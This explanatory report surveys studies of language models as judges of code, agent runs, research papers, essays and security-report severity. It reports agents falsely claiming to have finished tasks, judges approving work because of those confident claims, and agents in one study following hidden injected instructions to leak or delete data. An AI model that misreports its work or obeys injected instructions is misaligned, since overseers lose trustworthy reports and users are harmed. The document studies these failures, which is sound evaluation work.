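Splitting a change into more pull requests also creates more chances for a false rejection. If each pull request has a 3.7% chance of being falsely rejected and errors are independent, splitting one correct change into ten gives a 31% chance of at least one false rejection. If Anthropic's tool reported findings on twenty 50-line pieces at the same rate as on its other small changes, it would report about 10 in total, compared with 7.5 for a single large change. The extra findings could be real bugs or false alarms.

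Project histories also give a reason not to make every change very small. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined 330,000 pull requests for bugs that had escaped review. The risk of an escaped bug was lowest in pull requests of around ten files and higher in very small and very large ones. Files that appeared later in a pull request had more escaped bugs. The study used records of past reviews and did not test model reviewers, and very small changes may carry more risk for reasons other than size, such as being urgent fixes.

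Splitting a change therefore makes the most sense when its parts are unrelated. If the shop's author renames `tmp` throughout the project and also changes the free-shipping limit, two pull requests make sense. But the new limit and the checkout message that tells customers about it belong in the same pull request, because a reviewer that sees only one of them may miss a mismatch between them.

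## Comparisons with human graders and task records: approving weak work

Models that check short programs against a written requirement tend to reject too much correct code. When models judge whether an agent has finished a task or how good a research paper is, most err by approving weak work. Researchers usually can't check these verdicts by running a test, so they compare them with the verdicts of people who have read the same paper or the full record of the task.

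### Runs that look finished

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Developers increasingly use another model to judge whether the agent did what the user asked. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 recorded agent runs on websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three people labeled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the runs.

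Each judge received the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots. It wrote a short explanation and then a verdict of success or failure. The last column of the table covers a harder subset of 284 runs, most of which the human graders had disagreed on.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted, hard subset |
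|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% |

In two-thirds of the errors across all judges, the judge accepted a run that had stopped short of the goal. False acceptances of every kind outnumbered false rejections by about three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges, partly because the collection contains more failed runs than successful ones. Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, had fairly similar error rates on both.

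Sun and colleagues' rates show that GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 119 successful runs and wrongly accepted only about 45 failed ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made slightly more false rejections than false acceptances. Both results contradict the paper's claim that accepting unfinished work was every judge's leading error.

Much of the difference between judges is in their thresholds for rejecting a run. Sonnet 4.6 distinguished successful from failed runs about as well as Opus 4.8 (d′ about 2.8 for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus), but it rejected runs only on stronger signs of failure (c about 0.55 for Sonnet and 0.06 for Opus).

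A lenient judge also makes the agents look better than they are. The agents succeeded in 43% of the runs, but at the rates in the table GPT-4o would report a success rate of 59%, and Qwen3-VL-30B one of 74%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which compared a model judge with human review of agents handling real transactions, recommends using the judge's measured error rates to correct such totals. If a is the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate, then

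true defect rate = (share rejected − r) / (1 − a − r)

GPT-4o rejected about 40.6% of the runs, so the formula gives (0.406 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.310 − 0.032), or 57%, the true share of failures. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which approved runs failed. It also depends on the error rates staying the same, but GPT-4o's false-acceptance rate was 31% on the full collection and 83% on the hard subset.

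On the hard subset, the best judge, Opus 4.8, was right on 69.7% of runs, the same score a judge would get by marking every run as a failure.

### The agent's account and the screen

To find out what the verdicts depended on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the judges' input at a time.

| Change | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
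| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Agent's reasoning and actions both removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

Rerunning a judge on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Choosing different screenshots therefore had no more effect than this randomness, while removing the text had a large effect. Judges also had more trouble with failures visible only on the screen than with bad plans, which appeared in the agent's written reasoning.

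One task required the agent to run `git status`. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account made the task look complete. In another task, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file. The formula returned zero, although the source data on the screen was nonzero.

These results show that judges rely on the text more than on the screenshots. That isn't a mistake in itself, because accuracy fell without the text, so the text must have contained useful information that the screenshots lacked. The list of actions also mattered more than the agent's reasoning. To show that confident claims of success mislead judges, an experiment has to separate those claims from the rest of the record.

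*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared runs in which the agent claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure. Three judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, gave the confident runs failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower on average, whether or not the agent had actually succeeded. An agent that failed was therefore more likely to get a bad verdict if it admitted the failure than if it claimed success.

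Removing the closing message did not solve the problem. The best judge on the customer-service tasks was Sonnet 4.5 when it was not shown the closing message, and its AUROC was only 0.64. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores separate two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In another group of tasks, the agents left no closing message, and judges treated a long, complicated series of actions as a sign that the work was complete, even if none of the actions had changed anything.

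### Inflated scores for weak papers

The machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS publish their reviews, so researchers can compare a model's scores with those that human reviewers gave the same papers. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, did this with 12 models and 898 papers, using scores from 1 to 10. Most of the models scored papers higher than people did. Llama 3.3 70B exceeded the human scores by the most, averaging 1.50 points higher at ICLR 2023, 1.81 at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 at NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4 scored papers lower than the human reviewers did at both ICLR conferences, by 0.45 and 0.54 points.

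*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5-mini's scores with people's on 1,441 papers. The model's average score was 6.86, compared with 5.70 for people, and most of the inflation was on weaker papers. The model rated ICLR papers 2.48 points higher than people did when the human average was 3.5, but 0.34 points lower when it was 7.5.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the model were fair. Human scores are noisy, and a paper that averages 3.5 has often drawn harsh reviewers by chance. A new set of reviewers would probably score it a little higher, and would score many of the top papers a little lower. This regression to the mean makes the inflation on weak papers look larger than it is, but it can't easily explain the average gap of more than a point across all papers.

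The model would also have been poor at screening out weak papers. Zhu and colleagues set the minimum score for acceptance at 5.0, because at least 95% of the ICLR papers accepted as posters had average human scores above it. GPT-5-mini gave 479 of the 500 rejected papers an acceptable score. The cutoff was generous, so many of these papers probably passed it on their human scores too. It was also based on human scores, so a reviewer that scores a point higher will pass more papers.

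The models also criticize different things than people do. Unclear presentation accounted for 24% of the weaknesses that human reviewers listed and 5% of those GPT-5-mini listed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models can follow badly written papers more easily than people can, so they may not notice when the writing is unclear. This could raise the scores of weak papers.

"Lenient" has a weaker meaning for paper reviews than for agent runs. Whether an agent ran `git status` is a matter of fact, but a paper has no correct score. The human reviewers might be too harsh, particularly at a conference that has to reject most papers.

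### Why the right average can hide weak work

One way to try to correct inflated scores is to use a stricter prompt. Zhu and colleagues tried three prompts on the ICLR papers. The standard one included a reference paper for each possible score, the second left them out, and the third told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee and assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. The averages in the last column were calculated from the published percentages.

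| Prompt | Papers scored 3 | Papers scored 5 | Papers scored 6 | Papers scored 8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 |
| Without reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 |
| Told to be very critical | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 |

The critical prompt brought the average down to 5.8, close to the human average of 5.7 for the two conferences together. This did not solve the problem, because the prompt mostly turned 8s into 6s and identified few additional weak papers. Afterwards, 73% of the papers had the same score, and the share with a 3 or a 5 had risen only from 18% to 20%.

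Psychologists call this bunching of scores compression. A simple formula shows how it hides weak work. Suppose human scores average 5.7 and the model's scores move only a quarter as far from that average:

model score = 5.7 + 0.25 × (human score − 5.7)

The model gives a score of 5.0, the acceptance cutoff, to a paper that people score 3, and 6.3 to one that people score 8. Its average still matches the human average exactly, because the overrated weak papers cancel out the underrated strong ones.

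If the model reported decimals, an editor could still identify the weak papers by their scores, which would be the lowest. But when the model has to choose from a few permitted scores, papers of very different quality tie, and no cutoff can separate them. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found an extreme case in ICLR 2025 reviews written entirely by models, where the average ratings were almost all between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the papers.

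### Measuring harshness

When reviewers score different work, a low average could mean that the reviewer is harsh or that the work is bad. Researchers in educational testing have long had this problem with human graders. One of their solutions is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the harshness of each grader together:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = q − d − h − tₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the grader gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. On the right, q is the quality of the work, d is the difficulty of the criterion, h is the harshness of the grader, and tₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching score k. Papers in this field call h "severity".

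Suppose a grader with h = 0 is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. For a grader with h = 1, the odds of a 4 over a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.37, so a grader choosing between those two scores gives the 4 only 27% of the time. A program finds the values of q, d, h and t that best fit all the scores. If one grader scores the same essays lower than everyone else, that grader's estimated harshness, h, is higher.

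Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied this method to 12 models scoring the same 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the models' average scores differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points higher than the human graders. The other 11 models averaged lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at 189 points below. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and little is known about the graders, so the comparison with them is less certain than the differences among the models.

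On four sets of English school essays, the spread among eleven models was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the average scores of two trained human graders differed by about 1%. Eleven models will naturally have a wider range than two people, but even after adjusting for this, the models' variation was 8 to 15 times that of the human graders.

People usually choose model graders by how well their scores correlate with human scores. Correlation would not reveal these differences, because subtracting 200 points from every essay's score leaves it unchanged. On the Brazilian essays, all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

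It would also leave the order of the essays unchanged. Sunkavalli tested whether harshness affects a different ranking, which orders the models by how well they agree with people. Correcting for harshness reversed the order of 16 pairs of models, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could have missed smaller effects, so it doesn't show that harshness never affects rankings.

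Harshness matters much more when a score has to reach a fixed pass mark. Of all the essays, 56% passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite when the pass mark was 600. Adjusting the model's scores using 100 human-graded essays cut that share to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed when they should have failed. A single adjustment can't correct a model that is too harsh on some essays and too generous on others.

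Compression would cause that problem, and the Rasch formula above doesn't account for it, because it gives each grader one harshness value for all work. On the Brazilian essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. To see how much of this was regression to the mean, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human grader's scores and compared the models' scores with the other grader's. The compression remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

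*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the Rasch model to compare nine language models with human raters of hateful comments. In its formula, a rater with high "severity" is reluctant to call comments hateful. All nine models had lower severity than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. But when rating the most extreme features, such as calls for genocide, they were generally more reluctant than their overall severity predicted, so one number per model was not enough to describe how they rated.

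### Why models approve in some settings and reject in others

The causes of leniency are uncertain because no study has given the same models both program reviews and these other tasks while changing one feature at a time. One cause is probably that the reviewer reads the author's own account of the work. Agents' logs and research papers both present the work from the author's point of view, whereas in most of the tests on short programs the reviewer sees a requirement and some code, with no claim that the code works. The effect of confident language on judges supports this explanation, as do the real pull requests described earlier in which models approved faulty code that matched its description. But most of the judges used by Sun and colleagues were lenient even though they had been warned that the action history might falsely claim success.

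Information about the author can affect a verdict even if it is irrelevant to the work's quality. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini review ten published papers with and without invented author names and real universities. Showing these details reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Papers attributed to less prestigious universities received lower quality scores than the same papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford. The model is an older one, and because it reviewed only good papers, the study doesn't show how much a famous university would help a bad paper.

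Missing evidence is another possible cause. A reviewer can see all of a short function, but the last five screenshots of a long task may not show whether the early steps worked. On runs from OSWorld, an older collection of desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues found that the false-acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37% once runs went beyond 16 steps. But in their main experiment, showing up to 16 screenshots brought no consistent improvement. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Sonnet 4.5's AUROC was almost the same with the full task specification (0.632) as without it (0.640). These judges often seem to have had relevant evidence but not used it.

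The form of the question probably affects leniency too. One objection is enough to reject a program, because a program that fails on a single valid input is incorrect, whereas a paper's score has to balance strengths against weaknesses. The agent judges had to decide whether the agent had "reasonably completed" the task, and their instructions said that mistakes along the way did not by themselves mean failure. This wording may encourage approval, although nobody has tested other wordings on the same runs. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly telling the judge to verify that the task is complete.

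Other experiments confirm that the form of a question can change how harshly a model judges. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some models became harsher and others more generous, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Four of the nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested became significantly less likely to call comments hateful when the order of the ten questions was reversed.

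*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which classifies failures seen in practice, warns that models asked for a score first tend to make up reasons for it afterwards. That can't explain the leniency toward computer-use agents, because those judges wrote their explanations before their verdicts. The paper attributes lenient code reviews to clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, which can distract a judge from what the program does when it runs. Comparing an answer with a fixed reference can also make a judge too strict. In one of the paper's examples, a judge failed a correct answer about a contract because the explanation lacked an expected phrase.

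Some models are much more lenient than others, even when the work and the prompt are the same. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous reviewer of papers and the only generous grader of the Brazilian essays. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 21 of 50 by a Qwen model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

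But a model that is harsh on one task can be lenient on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest grader of the Brazilian essays, yet it accepted a fifth of the failed agent runs and rejected hardly any successful ones.

Training can make a lenient model stricter. Sun and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 97,000 judgments that several strong judges had agreed on, then gave it a shorter round of training focused on false claims of success. The model's false-acceptance rate fell from 40.1% to 14.0%, while its false-rejection rate rose from 1.1% to 13.4%. Overall accuracy improved from 76.7% to 86.1%, but d′ fell from about 2.5 to 2.2, so the gain came from a stricter threshold.

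## Comparing severity ratings with agreed labels

A severity rating helps a team decide whether a finding should hold up the merge or can wait, and which known bugs to fix first. At GitLab, which makes software for hosting code, each development group gets a monthly list of ten open bugs, ordered first by severity, according to the company's *Bug Prioritization*. Some review tools also use the rating to filter which findings the author sees.

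A severity rating that is too low can hide a real bug, while one that is too high can let a trivial problem delay the merge or push a worse bug down the list.

### Agreement, direction and use of the scale

To judge whether a reviewer's severity ratings are well calibrated, researchers compare them with labels that people have agreed on. They look at how often the two match, whether the errors are mostly too high or too low, and whether the reviewer uses every level.

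Suppose a team has agreed on the severity of ten findings and a model then rates the same ten.

| Agreed label | Model says Low | Model says Medium | Model says High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (4 findings) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Medium (4 findings) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| High (2 findings) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model matches the team on six findings. It rates the other four too high, including three of the four that the team rated Low.

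Weighted kappa is a common measure of agreement on an ordered scale. It penalizes large errors more than small ones and allows for agreement by luck:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the simplest version of weighted kappa, disagreement is the average number of levels between the two ratings. The model is one level off on four of ten findings, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. The chance figure is the average disagreement expected if the team's labels were paired with the model's ratings at random. The team calls 40% of findings Low and the model calls 30% High, so 12% of random pairs would combine a Low label with a High rating. Those pairs are two levels apart, so they add 0.24. All the combinations add up to 0.8. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

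Some researchers square the number of levels between the two ratings, which raises the kappa for these same ratings to 0.63, so values from different studies may not be comparable. Kappa also can't show whether the model's ratings are too high or too low. If the team and the model swapped ratings, kappa would still be 0.5, but the model's wrong ratings would all be too low instead of too high.

### Half the security reports at the right level

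Many companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report security holes. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could rate such reports using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual standard for rating security holes.

CVSS has eight components. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access it requires, and whether a user has to do something. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays unaltered) and availability. The last, scope, records whether the attack reaches beyond what the faulty software has authority over. A fixed formula turns the components into a score from 0 to 10, which determines the severity level.

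Feng and colleagues used 240 reports from the bounty platform Huntr for which the reporter and the company had agreed on all eight components.

| Level | CVSS score | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | 43 |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | 77 |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | 94 |
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | 25 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

The eight models, most of them old, were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-R1, two Llama 3.1 models and three small open models. Some prompts included an example report, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The best results came from GPT-4o and the larger Llama, which both gave the right level to 49.58% of reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have scored 39.17%, and a much simpler program based on word frequencies scored 42.92%.

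Training a small Qwen model on other bounty reports raised its accuracy to 56.25%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same 240 reports to choose the training settings.

Most of the wrong scores were too high. Depending on the model and prompt, the score was too high on 45% to 91% of reports and too low on 7% to 48%, so at least one combination must have erred about equally in both directions. The errors were often large, and even the combination with the smallest average error was off by 1.58 points.

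The models did worst on the Low reports. When the prompt included an example, no model rated more than one of the 25 correctly. Seven of the eight models rated too many reports High. The overall accuracy figure partly hides the errors on Low reports, because getting all of them wrong lowers it by only about 10 percentage points.

### Three reasons for high scores

To find out why the scores were too high, Feng and colleagues read the models' explanations for four reports and identified three confusions.

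The models rated possible damage as if it had happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, for example to plant login keys. The agreed rating for confidentiality was None, because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer chose High. DeepSeek-R1's explanation was that overwriting files could let an attacker run code, which could then expose data.

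The models also confused the amount of damage with its scope. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker damage all of a computer's system files. Scope is unchanged because Word already has authority over those files, but all eight models rated it as changed. A newer model rated it correctly, though it may have memorized the example.

When a report left something out, the models tended to assume the worst, often noting the gap and then giving a higher rating. This isn't always a mistake, since the CVSS user guide recommends assuming a "reasonable worst case" for code libraries, whose authors can't know how other programs will use them.

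The third confusion may explain why Low reports were so hard to recognize. A reviewer can justify a high rating with one plausible attack, but a low rating claims that nothing worse is possible. In the shop example, the 50-euro bug is minor only if nothing else, such as the refund system or the tax records, depends on `order_total`. A report on one flaw rarely contains enough information to rule that out.

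Bounty reports probably add to the problem because rewards usually increase with severity, which gives reporters a reason to describe the worst that could happen. But four reports are too few to show how often each confusion occurs in the other 236.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Some scores were wrong because the models calculated them badly. For a flaw with the worst possible value for every component, DeepSeek-R1 and the larger Llama both gave a score of 9.8. The correct score is 10.0:

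- The CVSS formula gives 6.05 for damage and 3.89 for ease of attack.
- Because scope changes, it multiplies their sum by 1.08, which gives 10.7.
- It caps the result at 10.0.

If scope had not changed, the damage part would be 5.87 with no multiplier, and the sum, 9.76, would round up to 9.8. The models' answer was therefore right for an otherwise identical flaw with unchanged scope. DeepSeek-R1 used a score recalled from an official calculator, while Llama used a made-up numerical weight for scope.

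Asking the model only for the eight components and calculating the score with a program removes every arithmetic error, but a wrong component still produces a wrong score.

A fixed rule can also work without a formula. AWS publishes a table for its coding assistant, Amazon Q, that assigns severity by what a flaw allows and how someone could exploit it. A flaw that can crash or slow down a system is Low if the attacker needs access to the system and Medium if the attack works over the internet. With a rule like this, a developer who disagrees with a rating can see which of the two judgments to question.

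### When the agreed labels disagree

Feng and colleagues also tried two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. Opus, which could run Python and read the CVSS specification, made no arithmetic errors. One report described a website that let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1.

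The researchers then had a model rewrite the report in a fixed form that separated what the reporter claimed from what the demonstration had shown. Opus lowered its score to 4.2, closer to the 3.5 in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of security holes. But the label on Huntr was 8.1 because it included the account takeover, so by that label Opus's first score was already too low and its second was further off.

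This is a problem for the main experiment, which used Huntr labels as the correct answers. If the people who set a label followed the same chain of possibilities as the model, the experiment would count the model's rating as correct. The two published scores matched for one of the four reports and fell in the same severity level for two. Four reports can't show how often human assessors disagree in general, and Feng and colleagues point out that no benchmark records this. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the models' 50% error rate comes from the models rather than the labels.

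### Rating what an agent has already done

Models did much better when they rated the harm an AI agent had already caused. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested agents that handled email, calendars and files while hidden instructions directed them to do something harmful. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then read logs of 188 runs and rated the worst result in each on a seven-level scale.

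| Level | Worst result | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harm | 94 |
| L1 | The agent attempted harm, but a safeguard blocked it | 0 |
| L2 | Reversible harm to the user only | 0 |
| L3 | Irreversible harm to the user only | 11 |
| L4 | An effect on someone else or on shared data | 79 |
| L5 | Someone gained extra access | 1 |
| L6 | A series of harmful actions of increasing severity | 3 |

The correct labels came from a program that applied fixed rules to each log. GPT-5.5 matched 90% of them, Opus 86% and Gemini 97%. Quadratically weighted kappa was between 0.88 and 0.97. On average, GPT-5.5 rated the runs 0.2 levels too high and Opus 0.3 levels too high, while Gemini showed almost no bias.

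These figures are weak evidence of how well the judges distinguish the finer levels, because 173 of the 188 runs were labelled L0 or L4. A judge that used only those two levels and got all of those runs right would have matched 92% of the labels, more than GPT-5.5 or Opus did.

All three judges rated every L6 run as L4. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that they identified the worst single action but missed the escalation. With only three such runs, other explanations are possible. The judges' instructions were to score "the single worst outcome", and that wording directs attention away from a series of actions. The L6 runs also came from tasks in which the agent sent data to an outsider and then deleted something. On this scale, sending data outside is L4 and deleting it is L3, so it isn't clear that the severity increased.

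The task was probably easier than CVSS scoring because the judges had a log of what the agent had done and didn't have to decide what an attacker might do next. The judges were also newer than most of the models in the CVSS study, which may explain part of the difference.

### How stable the ratings are

Studies of usability, or how easy software is to use, have a standard scale for rating the severity of problems: 0 (not a problem), 1 (cosmetic), 2 (minor), 3 (major) and 4 (a catastrophe that the developers must fix before release). In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) had GPT-4o review the code of 30 websites against ten usability principles, three times per website in separate sessions.

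Two sessions gave exactly the same rating 56% of the time on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. Even these figures may overstate how consistently GPT-4o rated severity, because a 0 meant it had found no problem, so some of the agreement was about whether a problem existed.

This compares GPT-4o only with itself, but it still puts an upper limit on how accurate the ratings can be. If one session has probability p of giving the correct rating, two independent sessions will both be correct with probability p². They will agree at least that often, since they may also agree on a wrong rating. They agreed only 56% of the time, so a single session can't be right more than about 75% of the time (the square root of 0.56), whatever the correct ratings are. GPT-4o also gave the top rating, 4, in only 9 of 885 ratings, although this may be reasonable for small demonstration sites.

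People don't reliably agree on usability ratings either. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) compared GPT-4 with five experts on each of two phone apps. They expected individual severity ratings to be too subjective, so three researchers agreed on each rating through discussion. The results show which problems GPT-4 and the experts found at each agreed severity level, but not how well GPT-4's own ratings matched the agreed ones.

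In the study by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 found 25 of the 31 major problems, while the experts together found 17. Of the 14 catastrophic problems, GPT-4 found 9 and the experts found 10. But the researchers judged that 95 of the 279 issues GPT-4 reported were not problems, compared with 9 of the 156 the experts reported.

### Do reviewers find the most serious bugs?

A reviewer does less harm if the bugs it misses are minor. Pereira and colleagues broke down the results of CR-Bench-v2, their benchmark of real pull requests, by the severity of the known bug. The table shows the share of bugs that each model found when it reread and revised its own review.

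| Reviewer | Low (13 bugs) | Medium (105 bugs) | High (56 bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6% | 27.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.8% | 26.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.1% | 20.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.7% | 12.7% | 16.1% |

The two GPT-5 models found high-severity bugs much more often than medium ones, but still missed more than half of them. The two smaller models showed no clear difference. The first column is very uncertain because it covers only 13 low-severity bugs.

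Claude Opus 4.5, not a person, assigned these severity labels after reading the bug report and the fix. Its instructions defined Low to include edge cases and High as broken core functions in common situations. Bugs that affect common situations may be easier to notice, so the labels could partly reflect how visible each bug was.

The benchmark could also have tested severity ratings directly. Pereira and colleagues instructed the models to rate every finding as high, medium or low, but did not compare those ratings with the labels.

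### What the levels mean in review products

The table compares the levels in five review products.

| Product | Levels, most serious first | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Review | Important, Nit | Important bugs need fixing before the merge |
| Codex | P0, P1, P2, P3 | Only P0 and P1 appear on GitHub |
| Gemini Code Assist | Critical, High, Medium, Low | Low findings are hidden by default |
| Copilot | High, Medium, Low | Helps developers choose what to fix first |
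| CodeRabbit | Critical, Major, Minor, Trivial | Indicates the importance of each comment |

Companies define their severity labels in varying detail. CodeRabbit, which sells a code reviewer, defines Critical as a possible system failure, security breach or loss of data, and Major as a significant effect on how the software works or how fast it runs. OpenAI's guide to Codex code review in GitHub does not define the labels P0 or P1. GitHub (2026) introduced Copilot's severity labels in May 2026 to help developers decide which comments to deal with first.

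Teams can change what counts as serious. Anthropic lets them redefine Important in a review instructions file, and its sample file reserves the label for problems that would break the software's behavior, leak data or prevent a team from undoing a release. OpenAI suggests that teams wanting Codex to report spelling mistakes in documentation tell it to treat them as P1. This gets the mistakes past the filter, but P1 then no longer always means a serious problem, so P1 counts can't be compared between teams that do this and teams that don't.

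Some products let teams hide findings below a chosen severity. Google's *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub* gives Medium as the default minimum severity for posting a comment, which a team can raise or lower. Qodo's *Configure severity levels and inline comment thresholds in pull requests* describes a similar setting for the comments its reviewer places beside the code. Anthropic's tool publishes the number of findings at each level in machine-readable form. A team can use these counts to block merges, but then a single mistaken Important label can hold up correct work.

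Severity is easy to confuse with other properties of a finding, such as the reviewer's confidence in it. A reviewer can suspect a disastrous bug without being sure it exists. CodeRabbit separates severity from the type of remark and from whether the fix belongs in the pull request under review, since a critical problem may be better fixed in a separate change.

Google's page and OpenAI's Codex guide don't report how often developers agree with the ratings. Anthropic described a case where its reviewer rated a one-line change as critical because it would have broken a service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem. This case doesn't show how many other critical ratings were right. The low share of findings that engineers marked as incorrect doesn't show this either, because an engineer can accept that a bug is real and still think its severity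 rating is wrong.

### From security reports to ordinary code review

The accuracy figures from the CVSS study probably don't apply to ordinary code review. The models were old, and they read reports by people who usually earned more for more serious flaws. They also couldn't look anything up, whereas a code reviewer with access to the whole project can check what calls a function, which may be what it needs to rate a bug as minor. The confusion about scope is also specific to CVSS.

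The difficulty of giving low ratings seems more likely to carry over to code review, at least for reviewers that see only the diff. It could also do more harm there, because minor findings are probably more common. Suppose 80 of 100 findings are minor and 20 are serious. A reviewer that rates all the serious findings and a quarter of the minor ones as serious would report 40 findings as serious, half of which are actually minor.

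But code reviewers can also give a fault too little weight, as Claude Haiku did when it named defects in patches and accepted the patches anyway. A team therefore can't assume that its reviewer's ratings are too high and lower them all by one level.

A team can check the model's ratings on its own work by having two engineers independently rate a sample of past findings without seeing the model's. If the engineers often disagree, the team needs clearer definitions of the severity levels before it can expect the model to do better. If they mostly agree, a table like the one for the ten findings would show which levels the model gets wrong and whether it rates them too high or too low.

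## Deciding whether a reported issue is real

People who disagree about how serious an issue is may also disagree about whether it is real, and a reviewer's error rates depend on who decides. When Farrag corrected the labels of disputed programs, the false-rejection rate under the prompt that asked only for a verdict fell by about two-thirds, even though the reviewers' answers stayed the same. Under the prompt that also asked for an explanation and a fix, the correction lowers the share of rejections that are wrong from 59% to 35% if 10 of every 100 submissions are defective.

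To decide whether a reported issue is real, researchers mainly check whether a person raised the same issue, ask a panel of experts, run the code, or ask another model. Suppose a model reviewer reports that a shop charges shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, when orders of 50 euros or more should ship free. If the human reviewer commented only on the name `tmp`, a comparison with human comments would count this real bug as a false alarm. Experts would accept the finding if they knew the shipping rule. Running the function would show a total of 55 euros, which is wrong only under that rule. A model judge that saw only the diff couldn't confirm the bug, because the diff doesn't contain the rule.

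### Tests that never ran

Running the code looks like the most objective method, but the result depends on the tests. In the collection that Jin and Chen used, each MBPP program came with three assertions, which are lines that stop the program with an error if a stated fact is false. Farrag discovered that the released code defined these assertions but never called them. A test of the shop function with the same mistake would look like this:

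```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([]) == 0
    assert candidate([20]) == 25
    assert candidate([50]) == 50
```

Running this file only defines `check`. Without a final line, `check(order_total)`, Python never compares any totals, so even the faulty shop function passes. The MBPP tests lacked the same kind of call, so every program that loaded passed, including all 533 supposedly correct ones and 252 faulty ones. When Farrag added the call, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the faulty ones did.

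The tests for the other two Python collections ran but were often too weak. Of the 40 faulty QuixBugs programs, 35 passed their tests. Jin and Chen had treated the benchmarks' reference solutions as correct, and they acknowledge that doing so could penalize a model for a reasonable objection.

Some of the mistakes counted several times because the pairs repeated requirements. The 533 MBPP pairs contained only 91 different requirements, each with one reference solution, so a reviewer that objected to a reference solution could be marked wrong about six times for the same objection. Eight reference solutions that failed stronger tests appeared in 46 pairs.

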